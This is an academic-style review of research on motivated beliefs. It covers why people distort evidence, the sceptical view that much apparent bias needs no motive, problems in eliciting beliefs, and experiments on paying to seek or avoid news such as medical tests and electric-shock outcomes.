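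Such flattering memories fit ego utility just as well as self-motivation. A case where confidence weakens motivation would separate the two. Suppose an exam is pass or fail, passing is worth 100, and the effort of an evening's study counts as a loss of 10. An able student would pass 80% of the time without studying and 95% of the time with it. In advance, she wants to study because the expected gain is 15, but with β at 0.6 that gain will seem worth only 9 when the evening comes, and she won't. A weak student's chance of passing would rise from 20% to 80%, so she will study. Like the athletes who put their victories down to luck, the able student would do better if she believed she was weak. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that experimenters could use such tasks to distinguish the motivation theory from its competitors.

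The same reasoning applies to frightening beliefs about the world. A smoker who wants to stop benefits from exaggerating the risk of lung cancer, because the fear helps her resist the next cigarette. Bénabou and Tirole mention studies suggesting that most people overestimate the health risks of smoking. Misinformation could also produce this error, but if people believed whatever made them comfortable smoking, we would expect them to underestimate the risks.

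### Beliefs as assets

In a 2011 paper on identity and morals, Bénabou and Tirole treated beliefs about oneself as assets that people build up and defend. They assumed that people are unsure of their own deeper values and remember what they did better than why they did it. People therefore treat their past conduct as evidence of who they are. Someone may visit a sick neighbour partly so that she can think of herself as kind. Later, when she has forgotten her reasons, she treats the visit as evidence of her kindness.

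The value of a belief about the outside world can also depend on what a person owns. A man who has spent 20 years in a trade he can't easily leave has more to lose than a newcomer from news that it is dying, so he should resist that news more strongly. If he convinces himself that the trade has a future, he will train further in it and have even more to lose. Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain why people keep investing in something that is failing. They also cite a study of land squatters, some of whom received legal title more or less at random. Those who did became more likely to believe that people can succeed on their own, although owning land may also have taught them that this was true.

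The value of a belief can also depend on the society a person lives in. Bénabou and Tirole report that 60% of Americans, but only about 30% of western Europeans, think effort is the key to success, and that these differences are unrelated to actual social mobility. They argue that where taxes and benefits are low, people gain a lot from working hard, so they have a strong reason to believe, and to teach their children, that effort leads to success. People who believe this then vote for low taxes. Where taxes and benefits are higher, the belief is less useful and fewer people maintain it.

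People don't necessarily benefit from these investments overall. If utility rises in exact proportion to the belief, the pleasure a person gains by hiding bad news equals the pleasure she loses by doubting good news. She is left with only the effort and the harm from any bad decisions.

Bénabou and Tirole suggest that when people get angry at a challenge to a belief, their anger is a sign that they are protecting it. They argue that someone who was merely confused would welcome more data. This inference seems hasty, since people also get angry when they think a speaker is insulting them or arguing in bad faith.

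### Finding excuses

Most people feel some obligation to be fair, which is easier to set aside if the other person doesn't deserve fairness. A 2011 draft by Di Tella and Perez-Truglia, *Conveniently Upset*, opens with a French proverb about a man who wants to kill his dog and so accuses it of rabies. In the published version, Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2015) tested the idea with a game played in pairs.

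An "allocator" and a "seller" each earned 10 tokens by doing short tasks. The allocator then decided how to divide the 20 tokens between them, while the seller chose how to sell all the tokens to the experimenter. He could accept 2 pesos per token, or 1 peso per token plus a side payment of 10 pesos for himself. If he took the side payment and the allocator kept the equal division of tokens, he would end up with 20 pesos and she would have 10. Taking five of his tokens would then make their earnings equal. An allocator who wanted more tokens therefore had a motive to believe that the seller had taken the side payment.

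Allocators who could take up to eight tokens guessed that 69% of sellers had taken the side payment, while those who could take only two guessed 49%, even though there was a prize for accuracy. The sellers didn't know about these limits, and the allocators knew that they didn't, so the limits should not have affected the guesses. In a second version with different payoffs, the guesses were 64% and 48%.

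*On Self-Serving Strategic Beliefs* (Ging-Jehli, Schneider and Weber, 2019) compared these guesses with what the sellers had done. The share of sellers who took the side payment was 75% in the first version and 66% in the second. The allocators with the most to gain from cynicism were therefore about right, while those with little to gain were much too trusting.

This pattern makes sense if an allocator cares more about a decent seller's earnings than a greedy one's. Suppose each token the seller keeps has a weight of 0.6 in her own utility if he is decent and 0.2 if he is greedy. Becoming ten percentage points more confident that he is decent raises the expected weight by 0.04. If she leaves him eight tokens, she gains 0.32 in utility by thinking better of him, but if she leaves him two, she gains only 0.08. She has a reason to think well of him in both cases, but the reason is weaker the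 more she takes. Ging-Jehli and colleagues point out that the model in the original study implies the same thing. On this reading, people do distort their beliefs about others by judging them too generously, and greed only stops them from doing so.

Later experiments have given mixed results. Ging-Jehli and colleagues repeated the game in Switzerland with a larger sample and again found that allocators who could take more were less trusting, but these allocators' guesses were no more cynical than neutral observers' guesses. In a different game, 80 people could take up to ten chips from a partner who might then take chips from them. On average, they expected a partner who still had all his chips to take 6.7. Neutral observers expected 6.3 and the partners took 5.6, but these differences could be due to chance.

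In *Upset but (almost) correct*, Verrina (2023) ran a version of the original game with 118 people in Cologne and found the opposite result. Among allocators who could take only two tokens, 86% thought their own seller had taken the side payment, compared with 57% of those who could take eight. The true share was 80%. Verrina used more neutral wording and a relatively larger side payment, and told allocators about their limits at the start. If the effect depends on such details, these experiments only weakly support the idea that people routinely think badly of others to excuse themselves.

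People can also find excuses by choosing when to stop looking for evidence. In *Fishing for Good News*, Chen and Heese (2025) studied people who could gain from a selfish choice and could gather evidence on whether it would hurt someone else. The selfish motive made them more likely to keep looking when the evidence so far suggested that the choice was harmful, and more likely to stop when it suggested that the choice was harmless. Kőszegi's would-be shop owner treats evidence about her talent in the same way. Like her, these people could reach a convenient belief without misreading anything. Chen and Heese found no evidence that the selfish motive left other people worse off. Their analysis suggests that this is because people who dislike the first evidence they see go on to collect more, and some of what they learn may change their minds.

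### Persuading other people

The biologist Robert Trivers has long argued that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others, and in 2011 he and the psychologist William von Hippel set out the argument in full. A liar has to remember the truth while telling a different story, and his nerves or the effort may give him away. Someone who believes his own story has neither problem. On this theory, self-deception evolved because it made people more convincing, and any comfort it brings is a by-product.

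Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested whether people become overconfident when they need to persuade others in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019). Participants did a difficult mental task, and half of them then learned that they could earn money by convincing others in a short face-to-face meeting that they had done well. Before the meeting, all participants privately stated how well they thought they had done. Those who expected to persuade someone were more overconfident than the rest. The researchers then gave participants partly random feedback, which made some more confident by chance, and the extra confidence made them more persuasive.

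This is the clearest evidence that persuasion is a motive in its own right. Both groups had done the same task and had the same reason to feel good about doing it well. They differed only in whether they expected the meeting. However, people who expect an interview may rehearse their strengths, which could bring their successes to mind even if they have no wish to fool themselves.

Schwardmann and van der Weele, with Egon Tripodi, then studied international debating competitions, where organizers randomly assign each team a side (*Self-Persuasion*, 2022). Debaters came to believe facts that favoured their assigned side and became more confident in its case. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments, and when the researchers increased the reward for accurate answers tenfold. Because the assignment was random, neither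 the debaters' earlier opinions nor their hopes for the world can explain the difference between the sides.

An older experiment suggests that people distort evidence mostly while taking it in. Bénabou and Tirole describe how Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of people the same file on a lawsuit over a traffic accident. One argued for the plaintiff and the other for the defendant, and delays in settling cost them both money. They also earned money for correctly predicting the judge's ruling. When people knew their roles before reading the file, their predictions were far apart and they often failed to settle. Those who learned their roles afterwards disagreed much less, although they had just as much to gain from winning.

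### Belonging to a group

Dan Kahan, a legal scholar who studies how people judge risk, has applied similar reasoning to politics. One person's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but it may greatly affect how her friends, customers and fellow churchgoers treat her. Kahan argues that people therefore assess evidence in whatever way keeps them in good standing with their groups, which he calls identity-protective cognition.

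In the belief-choice formula, b = p + a/(M + 2c), the reward for accuracy, M, is close to zero, while *a* now stands for the social value of the belief and may be large. Distortion should therefore be severe, even when the belief is unpleasant, such as an environmental group's conviction that the climate will warm dangerously. Kahan also expects skilled reasoners to be especially prone to distortion, because they are better at finding fault with unwelcome evidence, and he has tested that prediction in experiments on party identity.

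Shared delusions can arise without a wish to belong. Bénabou and Tirole describe firms in which each person's future depends on everyone else's decisions. If colleagues ignore a warning and carry on, the coming losses will be larger, so the warning becomes more painful to accept and each person has more reason to ignore it too. An entire organization can end up in denial even if nobody in it cares what the others think of them, because the motive is anticipatory utility.

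### Where this view departs from the comfort view

Ego utility is the only motive in this account that depends on the belief being pleasant, as comfort does. The motives also lead people towards different beliefs, and should stop operating under different conditions.

| Motive | Belief it favours | When the bias should disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort about the future | Things will turn out well | The person has no feelings about the outcome |
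| Liking oneself | I am able and decent | The news has no bearing on the self |
| Staying motivated | Effort is worthwhile | There is nothing left to do |
| Excusing selfishness | The other person deserves it, or won't be hurt | Selfishness would gain nothing |
| Persuading or belonging | My side is right | There is nobody to win over |

Everyday cases often mix several of these motives. A patient who is too hopeful about a painful treatment may be calming her fears, giving herself the will to continue, or reassuring her family. Thaler likewise notes that theories about people's own morals or finances can fall on both sides of the divide. Finding that people are too optimistic about their own lives therefore does little to settle which view is right.

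News about strangers, such as the survival rate of children with leukaemia, separates the views better. But someone could still defend a narrower comfort view, that people distort only their beliefs about what will happen to themselves. Testing that version requires an outcome that matters to the participant but that she can't influence, that reflects neither well nor badly on her, and that she has no reason to discuss with anyone. Waiting alone to find out whether she will get an electric shock comes close to meeting these conditions.

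## The view that most apparent bias needs no motive

The comfort view and its rival both start from the premise that people distort evidence, and disagree about why. Sceptics argue that people who reason correctly, and don't care what the answer is, would produce many of the results taken as signs of distortion. Such people would still differ in what they know and whom they trust, and researchers could still misread their answers.

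### Most people can rationally think they are above average

When researchers ask drivers to compare themselves with others, far more than half usually say they are better than the median driver. Only half can be right, but in 2011 the economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra showed that this result doesn't prove drivers are overconfident.

Suppose 100 new drivers know that half of them are safer than the other half, but not who is in which half. In their first year, 5 of the 50 safer drivers and 25 of the 50 riskier ones have an accident. That leaves 70 drivers with a clean record, of whom 45 are in the safer half, so each of the 70 should put her chance of being in it at 64%. The 30 who had an accident should put theirs at 17%. If a researcher asks all 100 which half they are probably in, 70% will say the safer half, even though all 100 have reasoned correctly.

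Kőszegi's would-be shop owners were also mostly optimists, but only because they stopped looking for evidence once it flattered them. These drivers have no self-image to protect. Most are optimists because a clean record is common and mildly reassuring, while an accident is rare and strong evidence of poor driving. On a task where success is rare, most people should think poorly of their ability. Suppose 100 people try a puzzle, and 25 in the better half and 5 in the worse half solve it. The 70 who fail should each put their chance of being in the better half at only 36%. Rational learning would therefore also produce the unevenness in overconfidence that Bénabou and Tirole took as a sign of motives.

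As with the shop owners, researchers can avoid mistaking this for overconfidence by asking for probabilities. If everyone in a group reasons correctly from accurate priors, their estimates of their own chances of being in the top half must average 50%. At most 71% of them can then put their chances at 70% or higher, because 71% of 70% is about 50%. If 80% did, some would have to be wrong.

Similar arithmetic applies to misfortunes. Suppose 5% of people get a certain illness. The one person in ten with a family history of it has a 41% chance, and everyone else has a 1% chance. Nine people in ten are then right to say that their risk is below average. On a questionnaire that runs from "much less likely" to "much more likely", the high-risk tenth's answers can do little to offset the others, so the average answer looks optimistic. *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, a 2017 paper that looked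 for a motivational bias in such comparisons and did not find one, points out that these statistical artefacts should grow as the misfortune gets rarer, which is the pattern earlier studies had found.

### Two honest people can trust different sources

Anna thinks there is an 80% chance that a new diet works, while Ben puts it at 20%. They both read that the diet works, in a magazine neither has seen before. Each thinks the magazine is equally likely to be always right or to print claims at random.

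In 100 cases like this, Anna would expect 40 endorsements of the diet from a reliable magazine and 25 from a random one. She should therefore put the probability that the magazine is reliable at 40 in 65, or 62%. Ben would expect 10 endorsements from a reliable magazine and 25 from a random one, so he should put the probability at 29%.

The next issue reports that a certain exercise prevents back pain. Anna and Ben both thought this had a 50% chance of being true before they read the article, but Anna should now believe it with 81% confidence and Ben with 64%. The whole difference comes from what they used to think about a diet, though an onlooker might suspect that Anna wanted the exercise to work.

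In real disputes, people mostly want their existing beliefs to be true, so a theory based on wishes and one based on prior beliefs predict the same behaviour. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) discuss this difficulty in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* and describe an experiment by Celniker and Ditto, who asked people whether they thought a policy worked and, separately, whether they supported it. Participants then judged the quality of a fictitious study of the policy, with or without knowing its results. Both their prior beliefs and their wishes affected their judgements. Measuring both is better than measuring only one, but people may have formed their prior beliefs to suit their wishes, or their wishes to suit their prior beliefs.

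Sceptics can also defend examining unwelcome evidence more closely. If someone has good reasons for her opinion, an argument against it probably does contain a mistake, so it is sensible to look for one. Hutmacher and colleagues reply that this defence depends on how she reached the opinion. If she chose her sources because she liked what they said, that opinion can't justify her later scepticism.

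### The dispute over misfortunes

The longest argument between sceptics and their opponents concerns an experiment by Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*. Nineteen people lay in a brain scanner and estimated their chance of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate, they saw the average chance for someone in similar circumstances. They estimated their own chances again in a second session.

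Participants moved their estimates further towards the average when they had overestimated a risk (good news) than when they had underestimated it (bad news). For each extra percentage point of error in the first estimate, they revised it by a further 0.72 points after good news but only 0.33 after bad news. All 19 participants showed this difference. They remembered the good and bad figures equally well, so forgetting does not explain the difference.

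Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, called the pattern a statistical artefact. They argued mainly that the figure describes an average person, and people may have good reason to think they are not average. Suppose Ruth, Sam and Tom all have healthy habits and correctly judge that their odds of an illness are half the average person's. They differ only in their guesses about the average risk, which turns out to be 30%.

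| | Guess for the average person | First estimate of own risk | Correct estimate after learning the average is 30% | How the 2011 method counts the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 40% | 25% | 18% | Bad |
| Sam | 20% | 11% | 18% | Bad |
| Tom | 60% | 43% | 18% | Good |

The illness is less common than Ruth thought, so she has had good news. But 30% is higher than her estimate of her own risk, so the 2011 method counts it as bad news and records her as moving seven points the wrong way. Sam moves about seven points the right way, so the average response to "bad" news is roughly zero. Tom drops 25 points after good news. All three have followed Bayes' rule, but together they look like people who accept good news and ignore bad news.

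Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, replied that real participants are not much like Ruth, Sam and Tom. In one of their earlier datasets, people's odds for themselves averaged 1.12 times their odds for others, which is close to equality. The simulation Shah and colleagues ran to show that Bayesians can look optimistic used an average of 0.70. Garrett and Sharot also cited two studies in which the bias remained after researchers sorted the news by people's guesses about the average. They found that participants fell further short of a Bayesian benchmark after bad news than after good news. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux (2017), in *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, likewise found optimism in people's answers but not in simulated Bayesian ones. However, *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* reports widespread conservatism and treats Shah and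 colleagues' findings as a reason to doubt much of the evidence for optimism.

Shah and colleagues found that people lowered their estimates of the chance of a pleasant event more readily than they raised them, the opposite of what we would expect if they favoured good news. Garrett and Sharot attributed this to the choice of events. If the true figure is 30% on a scale from 0 to 100, a person can guess up to 70 points too high but only 30 too low, so she has more room to move down than up. They simulated people who guessed at random and then moved a random part of the way towards the true figure. With Shah and colleagues' events, the simulated people looked optimistic about misfortunes and pessimistic about pleasant events in all 1,000 simulated experiments.

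This is a good reply, but it also supports the sceptics' general case, since it shows that random guessing can produce apparent optimism about misfortunes. Garrett and Sharot then tested 142 people on everyday events whose frequencies centred on the middle of the scale. For unpleasant events, people changed their estimates by 10.7 points after good news and 6.6 after bad. For pleasant events, the gap was much smaller, at 8.7 against 7.8. *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* mentions another study that found no bias for pleasant events.

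If the asymmetry comes from the method, it should also appear when nobody cares about the event. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Optimism where there is none*, which reports three preregistered studies with 300 participants in total. People responded more to learning that they had overestimated the likelihood of a neutral event than to learning that they had underestimated it. But the results varied between samples and methods of analysis in ways that Burton and colleagues could not interpret.

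Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, objected that the true figures again averaged about 30% on a 100-point scale, and that each person had only about seven neutral events in each direction. When they added a fourth experiment, which Burton and colleagues had left out of their combined results, three of the four supplementary analyses narrowly lost statistical significance (p = 0.06, 0.06 and 0.07). In their own study, Garrett and Sharot asked 100 people about events such as buying laundry detergent, with frequencies centred on the middle of the scale, and found no asymmetry in their main analysis.

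Three other analyses of the same data disagreed, however. Two found that people responded more when an event was more likely than they had thought, and one found the reverse. This gives some support to Burton and colleagues' complaint that the answer depends on the method of analysis. The economist Alexander Coutts, using a different kind of task, also found asymmetric updating even when the news was neither good nor bad for anyone.

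The asymmetry for misfortunes has held up in more checks than the sceptics' 2016 paper would suggest, and it may well be real, but it is still poor evidence of a motive. In this design, participants get good news only if their first guess was too pessimistic, so people who get good news about an illness already held different beliefs about it from those who get bad news. Statistical controls reduce this problem, but less reliably than random assignment would.

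### When a bet reveals a wish

Economists pay people for accurate answers, so every stated belief is a bet. How a person bets depends both on how likely she thinks each outcome is and on how much she would value the money in that outcome. Decision theorists call this the identification problem and have known about it since the early days of their field.

Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives the example of a woman who thinks her paralysed husband has a 10% chance of recovering. Suppose she is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. An observer who assumes that money is worth the same to her either way will infer that she thinks he has a 90% chance of recovering. But she would value a dollar 81 times as much if he recovered, because they could spend it together. If an expert also put his chance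 at 10%, the observer would conclude that she was deceiving herself, even though she and the expert agree.

A much smaller difference in value can mimic ordinary wishful thinking. Take the woman from the earlier payment scheme, who states her chance of having scored in the top half on a test. Let p be her true belief, and suppose the prize is worth w times as much to her if she did well. A bet on herself is then worth pw, and a lottery that pays with probability x is worth x(pw + 1 − p). She should state the x that makes them equal:

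x = pw/(pw + 1 − p).

If she believes 50% and w is 1.22, she should state 55%. The belief-choice formula gave the same 55% for someone whose belief had actually risen by five points through wishful thinking. Bets can also hide real wishful thinking, because a person who would need the money most if things went badly has a reason to bet on the bad outcome.

In this formula, her stated odds are always w times her true odds. If good news doubles her true odds, it also doubles her stated odds, so a fixed w makes her look overconfident but does not make her updating look asymmetric. Other tastes can make her look overconfident and her updating look asymmetric. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* (Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli, 2020) models people who get an extra thrill from winning by their own performance, which raises every probability they state by the same proportion. If the proportion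 is 18%, someone who correctly moves from 50% to 67% or 33% will state 59%, then 79% or 39%. Her stated odds rise by a factor of about 2.6 after good news but fall by a factor of only 2.2 after bad news.

Benoît and colleagues estimated the 18% themselves. They compared the usual payment scheme, where people choose between betting on themselves and betting on a random draw, with one where people choose between bets on their own performance in two different tasks. Both options in the new scheme are bets on themselves, so liking such bets no longer affects the choice. Under this scheme, people gave themselves an average 54% chance of being in the top half, whereas a rational group would average 50%. Benoît and colleagues conclude that at least 68% of what the usual scheme would count as overconfidence is deliberate overstatement. That is a serious correction to the literature on overconfidence,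 but it leaves some overconfidence unexplained.

Tsakas's remedy is to ask about something the person has no stake in. Suppose the wife learns that her husband is in a drug trial, with an equal chance of getting the drug or a placebo. The experimenter asks her how likely it is that he got the placebo if he recovers, and if he doesn't. Once the outcome is taken as given, she has no reason to care which he got, so she can bet on it without her hopes affecting her answer. If she answers 12.5% and 75%, she must think that 40 out of 100 such patients would recover, since the overall chance of a placebo is 50%. Five of those 40 would have had the placebo, as would 45 of the 60 who don't recover. So 5 of the 50 placebo patients recover, which means she really believes he has a 10% chance of recovering without the drug.

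Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, compares this to the use of instrumental variables in statistics, where researchers swap an assumption they can't defend for one they can. An experimenter can use a doctor's opinion that has a known chance of being worthless instead of a drug trial. The method requires people to give coherent answers to conditional questions, which many find hard. Tsakas suggests using extra data to correct for people who don't follow Bayes' rule.

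*Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences* (Salonia, 2025), a working paper from Tor Vergata in Rome, considers how to identify the value people place on beliefs themselves. This value can't be inferred from the information people seek if they follow Bayes' rule. Evidence leaves a Bayesian's belief unchanged on average, so if the utility of Henrik, the widget maker, rose in exact proportion to his belief in his talent, he would make the same choices however much he cared about that talent.

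Salonia's solution depends on people knowing that they will distort evidence. In one proposed experiment, a woman gives money to a stranger, but only an unknown share of it arrives. She would enjoy believing that most of it does, but the belief would also lead her to give more. The experimenter offers her a signal about the share and lets her fix in advance how much she will give after each possible signal. If she wants both the signal and the chance to fix her donations, she must expect to misread the signal. Salonia cites evidence that most people with inconsistent plans are at least partly aware of the inconsistency. But someone who deceives herself without noticing, as Brunnermeier and Parker suppose, would see no need to fix her donations in advance, so the test would not detect her self-deception.

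### What a separating experiment needs

To show that a motive distorts inference, an experimenter needs to compare conditions in which participants hold equal priors and receive equally informative signals. She should also tell participants how reliable the signals are, or they may trust them differently for the same reason that Anna and Ben trusted the magazine differently. To equalize priors, Thaler tells each participant that the truth lies above or below their own median guess, so that both messages start out equally believable.

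A researcher testing for motivated reasoning also has to vary the motive at random. Comparing beliefs about cancer with beliefs about laundry detergent isn't enough, because people know different things about the two. The results from the debaters in Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele's study are much harder for sceptics to explain away, because organizers assigned the debaters' sides at random. A researcher could vary fear in the same way, by tossing a coin to decide who faces an electric shock.

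Experimenters should reward truthful answers, or participants may simply say what sounds good. But the motive can change how much participants value the reward. Experimenters should therefore either reward judgements in which participants have no other stake, such as whether a source is reliable, or check that the prize is worth the same to them whichever answer is true.

Finally, she needs to measure the feeling, for example by asking people how happy each answer would make them or how anxious they are while they wait. Random assignment can show that a threat changed people's beliefs, but not that they changed them to feel better. She needs this measure just as much when beliefs don't change, because the experiment hasn't tested the comfort view if people don't care which answer is true.

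## Do people pay to keep or avoid beliefs they cannot use?

People have a motive to distort evidence only if they care what they believe. Economists mostly test whether people care by offering them news they can't act on and seeing whether they will give anything up to hear or avoid it.

Suppose a woman holds a raffle ticket with an even chance of winning $10. The draw has taken place, and the organizer will announce the result in half an hour. Hearing it now wouldn't change the result or help her spend the money, so in standard theory she shouldn't pay anything to hear it now or to avoid hearing it early. If she does pay, she seems to care about what she believes during that half hour.

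Indifference is harder to interpret, because someone whose pleasure rises in exact proportion to her belief would also pay nothing, however much she cared. This method can therefore show that beliefs have value, but it cannot rule that out.

A standard decision maker may well pay for news that could improve a decision, so paying is a puzzle only when people do it to avoid such news.

### Refusing a medical test

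Huntington's disease is an incurable brain disorder that usually appears in middle age and kills about 20 years later. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it, and since 1993 a blood test has been able to show whether they did. The result matters for decisions about when to retire and whether to have children. *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) used data on 1,001 people at risk in the United States and Canada, none of whom had taken the test when they joined the study. Over ten years, only about 7% took it.

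The test costs $200 to $300, or perhaps twice that with the counselling most centres require. Only 20% of participants said the expense was an important reason for not testing, and 8% said the time was, while 60% said they preferred to live with uncertainty. Canadians face lower costs and don't have to fear losing their health insurance, but they were only slightly more likely than Americans to take the test before they had symptoms (7% against 5%).

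In *Fantasy and Dread*, Ganguly and Tasoff (2016) showed 194 students graphic pictures, then offered them tests for two herpes viruses, HSV-1, which causes cold sores, and HSV-2, which affects the genitals. Thirteen students (7%) gave up $10 to avoid the HSV-1 test, and 23 (12%) did so to avoid the HSV-2 test. Students who avoided a test still gave blood, according to Claremont Graduate University (2014), where Tasoff works, so a fear of needles doesn't explain their choice. About twice as many students gave up $10 to get the HSV-2 test as to avoid it, which is unsurprising because the result is useful.

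Ganguly and Tasoff conclude that people avoid news more when the possible outcome is worse. The abstract of *Fantasy and Dread* reports that students were three times as likely to avoid the HSV-2 test, but that ratio covers only the half who made the medical choices before another task. Among all 194 students, the ratio is less than two to one. In a further survey about two imaginary diseases, people rated one much more frightening than the other (6.1 against 4.4 on a seven-point scale), but nearly equal shares said they would avoid the test (15% for the more frightening disease and 16% for the milder one).

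The students' answers also weaken the evidence that people will pay to spare themselves distress. Of the 25 who had paid to avoid a test, 15 later said they would like to know whether they had herpes. Nine of the other ten mentioned stress or anxiety, but some of them had practical reasons too. Five of the ten worried that other people would find out, and three that insurers would. Four didn't want to feel responsible for infecting anyone.

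### Waiting to hear about a shock

*Beliefs and Utility* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2016), later published as *Attention and Dread* (2024), gave people news about something they could not prevent, which removed most practical reasons to prefer hearing it early or late. Each participant picked five envelopes from a set of ten, half of which contained a red card. Anyone with three or more red cards would get a series of 30 painful electric shocks 15 minutes later. Participants chose whether the experimenter opened their envelopes at once or after 12 minutes. The shocks mattered to people, since a separate group wanted 8.30 euros on average to undergo them.

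In an experiment by Falk and Zimmermann, 76% of 92 people wanted to know at once whether they would get a shock. The share was much the same when the researchers changed the rules so that the chance of a shock was above 99% or below 1%.

Fewer people wanted early news when they had something else to think about. One group of 30 spent the wait doing a general-knowledge quiz for money, at a second computer from which they couldn't see the shock device. In this group, 48% wanted early news, compared with 80% of a similar group who had nothing to do while they waited. The quiz group might have declined early news in order to concentrate on the quiz, so Falk and Zimmermann repeated the comparison with a chance of winning two euros in place of the shocks. Early news was then slightly more popular among people with the quiz (69% against 62%).

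This suggests that dread depends on attention as well as belief. Someone who puts the chance of a shock at 50% suffers less if she isn't thinking about it. The role of attention may also help explain why so few people take the Huntington's test, since they can spend decades thinking about other things. The groups were small, though, and because nobody had to pay for their choice, the experiment doesn't show how strong their preferences were.

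### Clues about a prize

Lotteries are less frightening than shocks, but they let researchers control exactly what people learn. Ganguly and Tasoff's students also had sealed envelopes that might contain a prize. When the prize was $10, 18% paid 50 cents to find out immediately and 36% paid the same amount to find out later. When it was $100, 43% paid to find out immediately and 25% paid to find out later.

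Whether people want to find out sooner also depends on whether the outcome is already fixed. In *Preferences for the resolution of uncertainty and the timing of information*, Nielsen (2020) found that people wanted information sooner when chance had already decided the outcome, but wanted to delay the resolution of a lottery that chance would decide in stages. Both groups would pay for the timing they preferred. A person's chance of winning can change in the same way in both cases, so preferences over beliefs about the prize don't by themselves explain the difference. Curiosity might, because there is nothing yet to know about an outcome that chance hasn't decided.

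*Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness* (Masatlioglu, Orhun and Raymond, 2023) varied the kind of clue people could get. In the first of three laboratory experiments, 700 people each had an even chance of winning $10, depending on a die that the experimenter had already rolled and covered with a cup. They chose between two sources of clues about the result, then worked on unrelated questions for about half an hour before learning it.

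In one such pair, the sources work as follows for 100 people, 50 of whom have won.

| | Good clue | Chance after it | Bad clue | Chance after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positively skewed source | 15 winners, 5 losers | 75% | 35 winners, 45 losers | 44% |
| Negatively skewed source | 45 winners, 35 losers | 56% | 5 winners, 15 losers | 25% |

The two sources are equally informative, but people widely preferred the positively skewed one, where good news is rare but strong and bad news leaves some hope. On average they put a higher price on positively skewed clues than on learning the whole truth. Across these experiments and two field studies on genetic risk of Alzheimer's disease and intelligence tests, between 11% and 30% of people avoided the most informative source. According to the University of Michigan's *OK, doc—just give it to me…skewed?*, some of these people would accept a positively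 skewed clue, but almost all refused negatively skewed ones. Gauriot, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Computational Reproduction of "Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness"*, reached the same results from the original data and confirmed them with other statistical tests.

Henrik, the widget maker whose utility depends on the square root of his belief, would rank the two sources the same way. His average utility from the belief would be 0.702 with the positively skewed source and 0.700 with the other, but 0.707 with no clue, so he would refuse both. The dip to 44% is four times as likely as the jump to 75%, so a person would accept the positively skewed clue only if she enjoys the jump more than four times as much as she minds the dip. She may still refuse to learn the whole truth if she would find it unbearable to know that she had lost.

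In *The Thrill of Gradual Learning*, Gul, Natenzon and colleagues (2024) found that people sometimes prefer the opposite pattern. They asked 125 students to pick one of three boxes and decide whether to open it first or last, with a minute between boxes. When only one box held $10, most students left their own box until last. Their chance of winning then either rose from a third to a half after the first box or fell straight to zero, so they were choosing gradual good news and sudden bad news. When two boxes held prizes, waiting meant sudden good news or gradual bad news, and students were more inclined to open their own box first.

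Gul and colleagues suggest that people care especially about the best and worst moments of a wait. With one prize, opening the box last gives half of the losers a minute of hope, when their chance of winning is 50%. With two prizes, it worries half of the winners, because their chance drops from 67% to 50% before they win. Models in which people simply like early news, or enjoy suspense, predict the same choice in both cases.

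Findings on gradual news also conflict. When Falk and Zimmermann let people facing shocks choose between opening all five envelopes at once and opening one every three minutes, 90% chose all at once, more than the 76% who preferred early news to late. Nielsen found no aversion to gradual news. People seem to care about what they believe while they wait, but no simple rule describes their preferences. The belief-choice formula doesn't explain them either, because its pleasure term is proportional to the belief, which implies that anyone who can't distort her beliefs is indifferent to how news arrives.

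### Other reasons for the same choices

Someone who pays for useless news may just be curious. *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants could pay to learn how much they would value a school. About 17% were willing to pay even when they had no chance of getting in. They are very unlikely to have been seeking comfort, since learning that they would have valued the school highly would not console them. Curiosity could also explain why people want early news about shocks or a $100 prize.

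Curiosity can't explain why anyone pays to avoid news, or prefers one of two equally informative clues. *The Demand for and Avoidance of Information*, by Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, reports five experiments with 2,361 people. People were more inclined to seek information when it seemed important or when the question had come up recently, even if they couldn't use it. Both results are consistent with curiosity. But people were also more inclined to seek information when they expected good news, which suggests that they cared what the answer would be.

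A second possibility is that people use the news in ways the experimenter can't see. Someone who learns early that a shock is coming can brace herself, and someone who knows she has won can plan a dinner. Ergin and Sarver, in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty*, show mathematically that a broad class of preferences about timing can be described as if the person took an unobserved action between one piece of news and the next. Choices about timing therefore can't by themselves rule out a hidden use. Protecting one's motivation is also a use, as it was for the clerk who did better without an aptitude test.

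Researchers can look for hidden uses of information by checking what people do after they receive it. *To Each Their Own* (2025) does this with workers who can pay to see, or not to see, information about their peers. Workers who avoid the information only because it is stressful should pay to avoid it before a task but work just as hard if they receive it anyway. If their effort changes, the information may affect their motivation.

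Regret is another reason to stay ignorant. A student with herpes may blame herself for a past encounter, and a parent who tests positive for Huntington's learns that each child has a 50% chance of inheriting it. Refusing the test may spare them regret for years, or for good. In the shock and prize experiments, everyone learns the outcome within the hour, so early news can only change when they feel any regret. People in Masatlioglu and colleagues' first experiment also had little to regret, because they chose neither their ticket nor the die roll.

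| Finding | Curiosity | Hidden uses | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing the Huntington's test | Can't explain it | Possible | Possible |
| Paying to avoid a herpes test | Can't explain it | Possible | Possible |
| Wanting early news of a shock | Possible | Possible | Unlikely |
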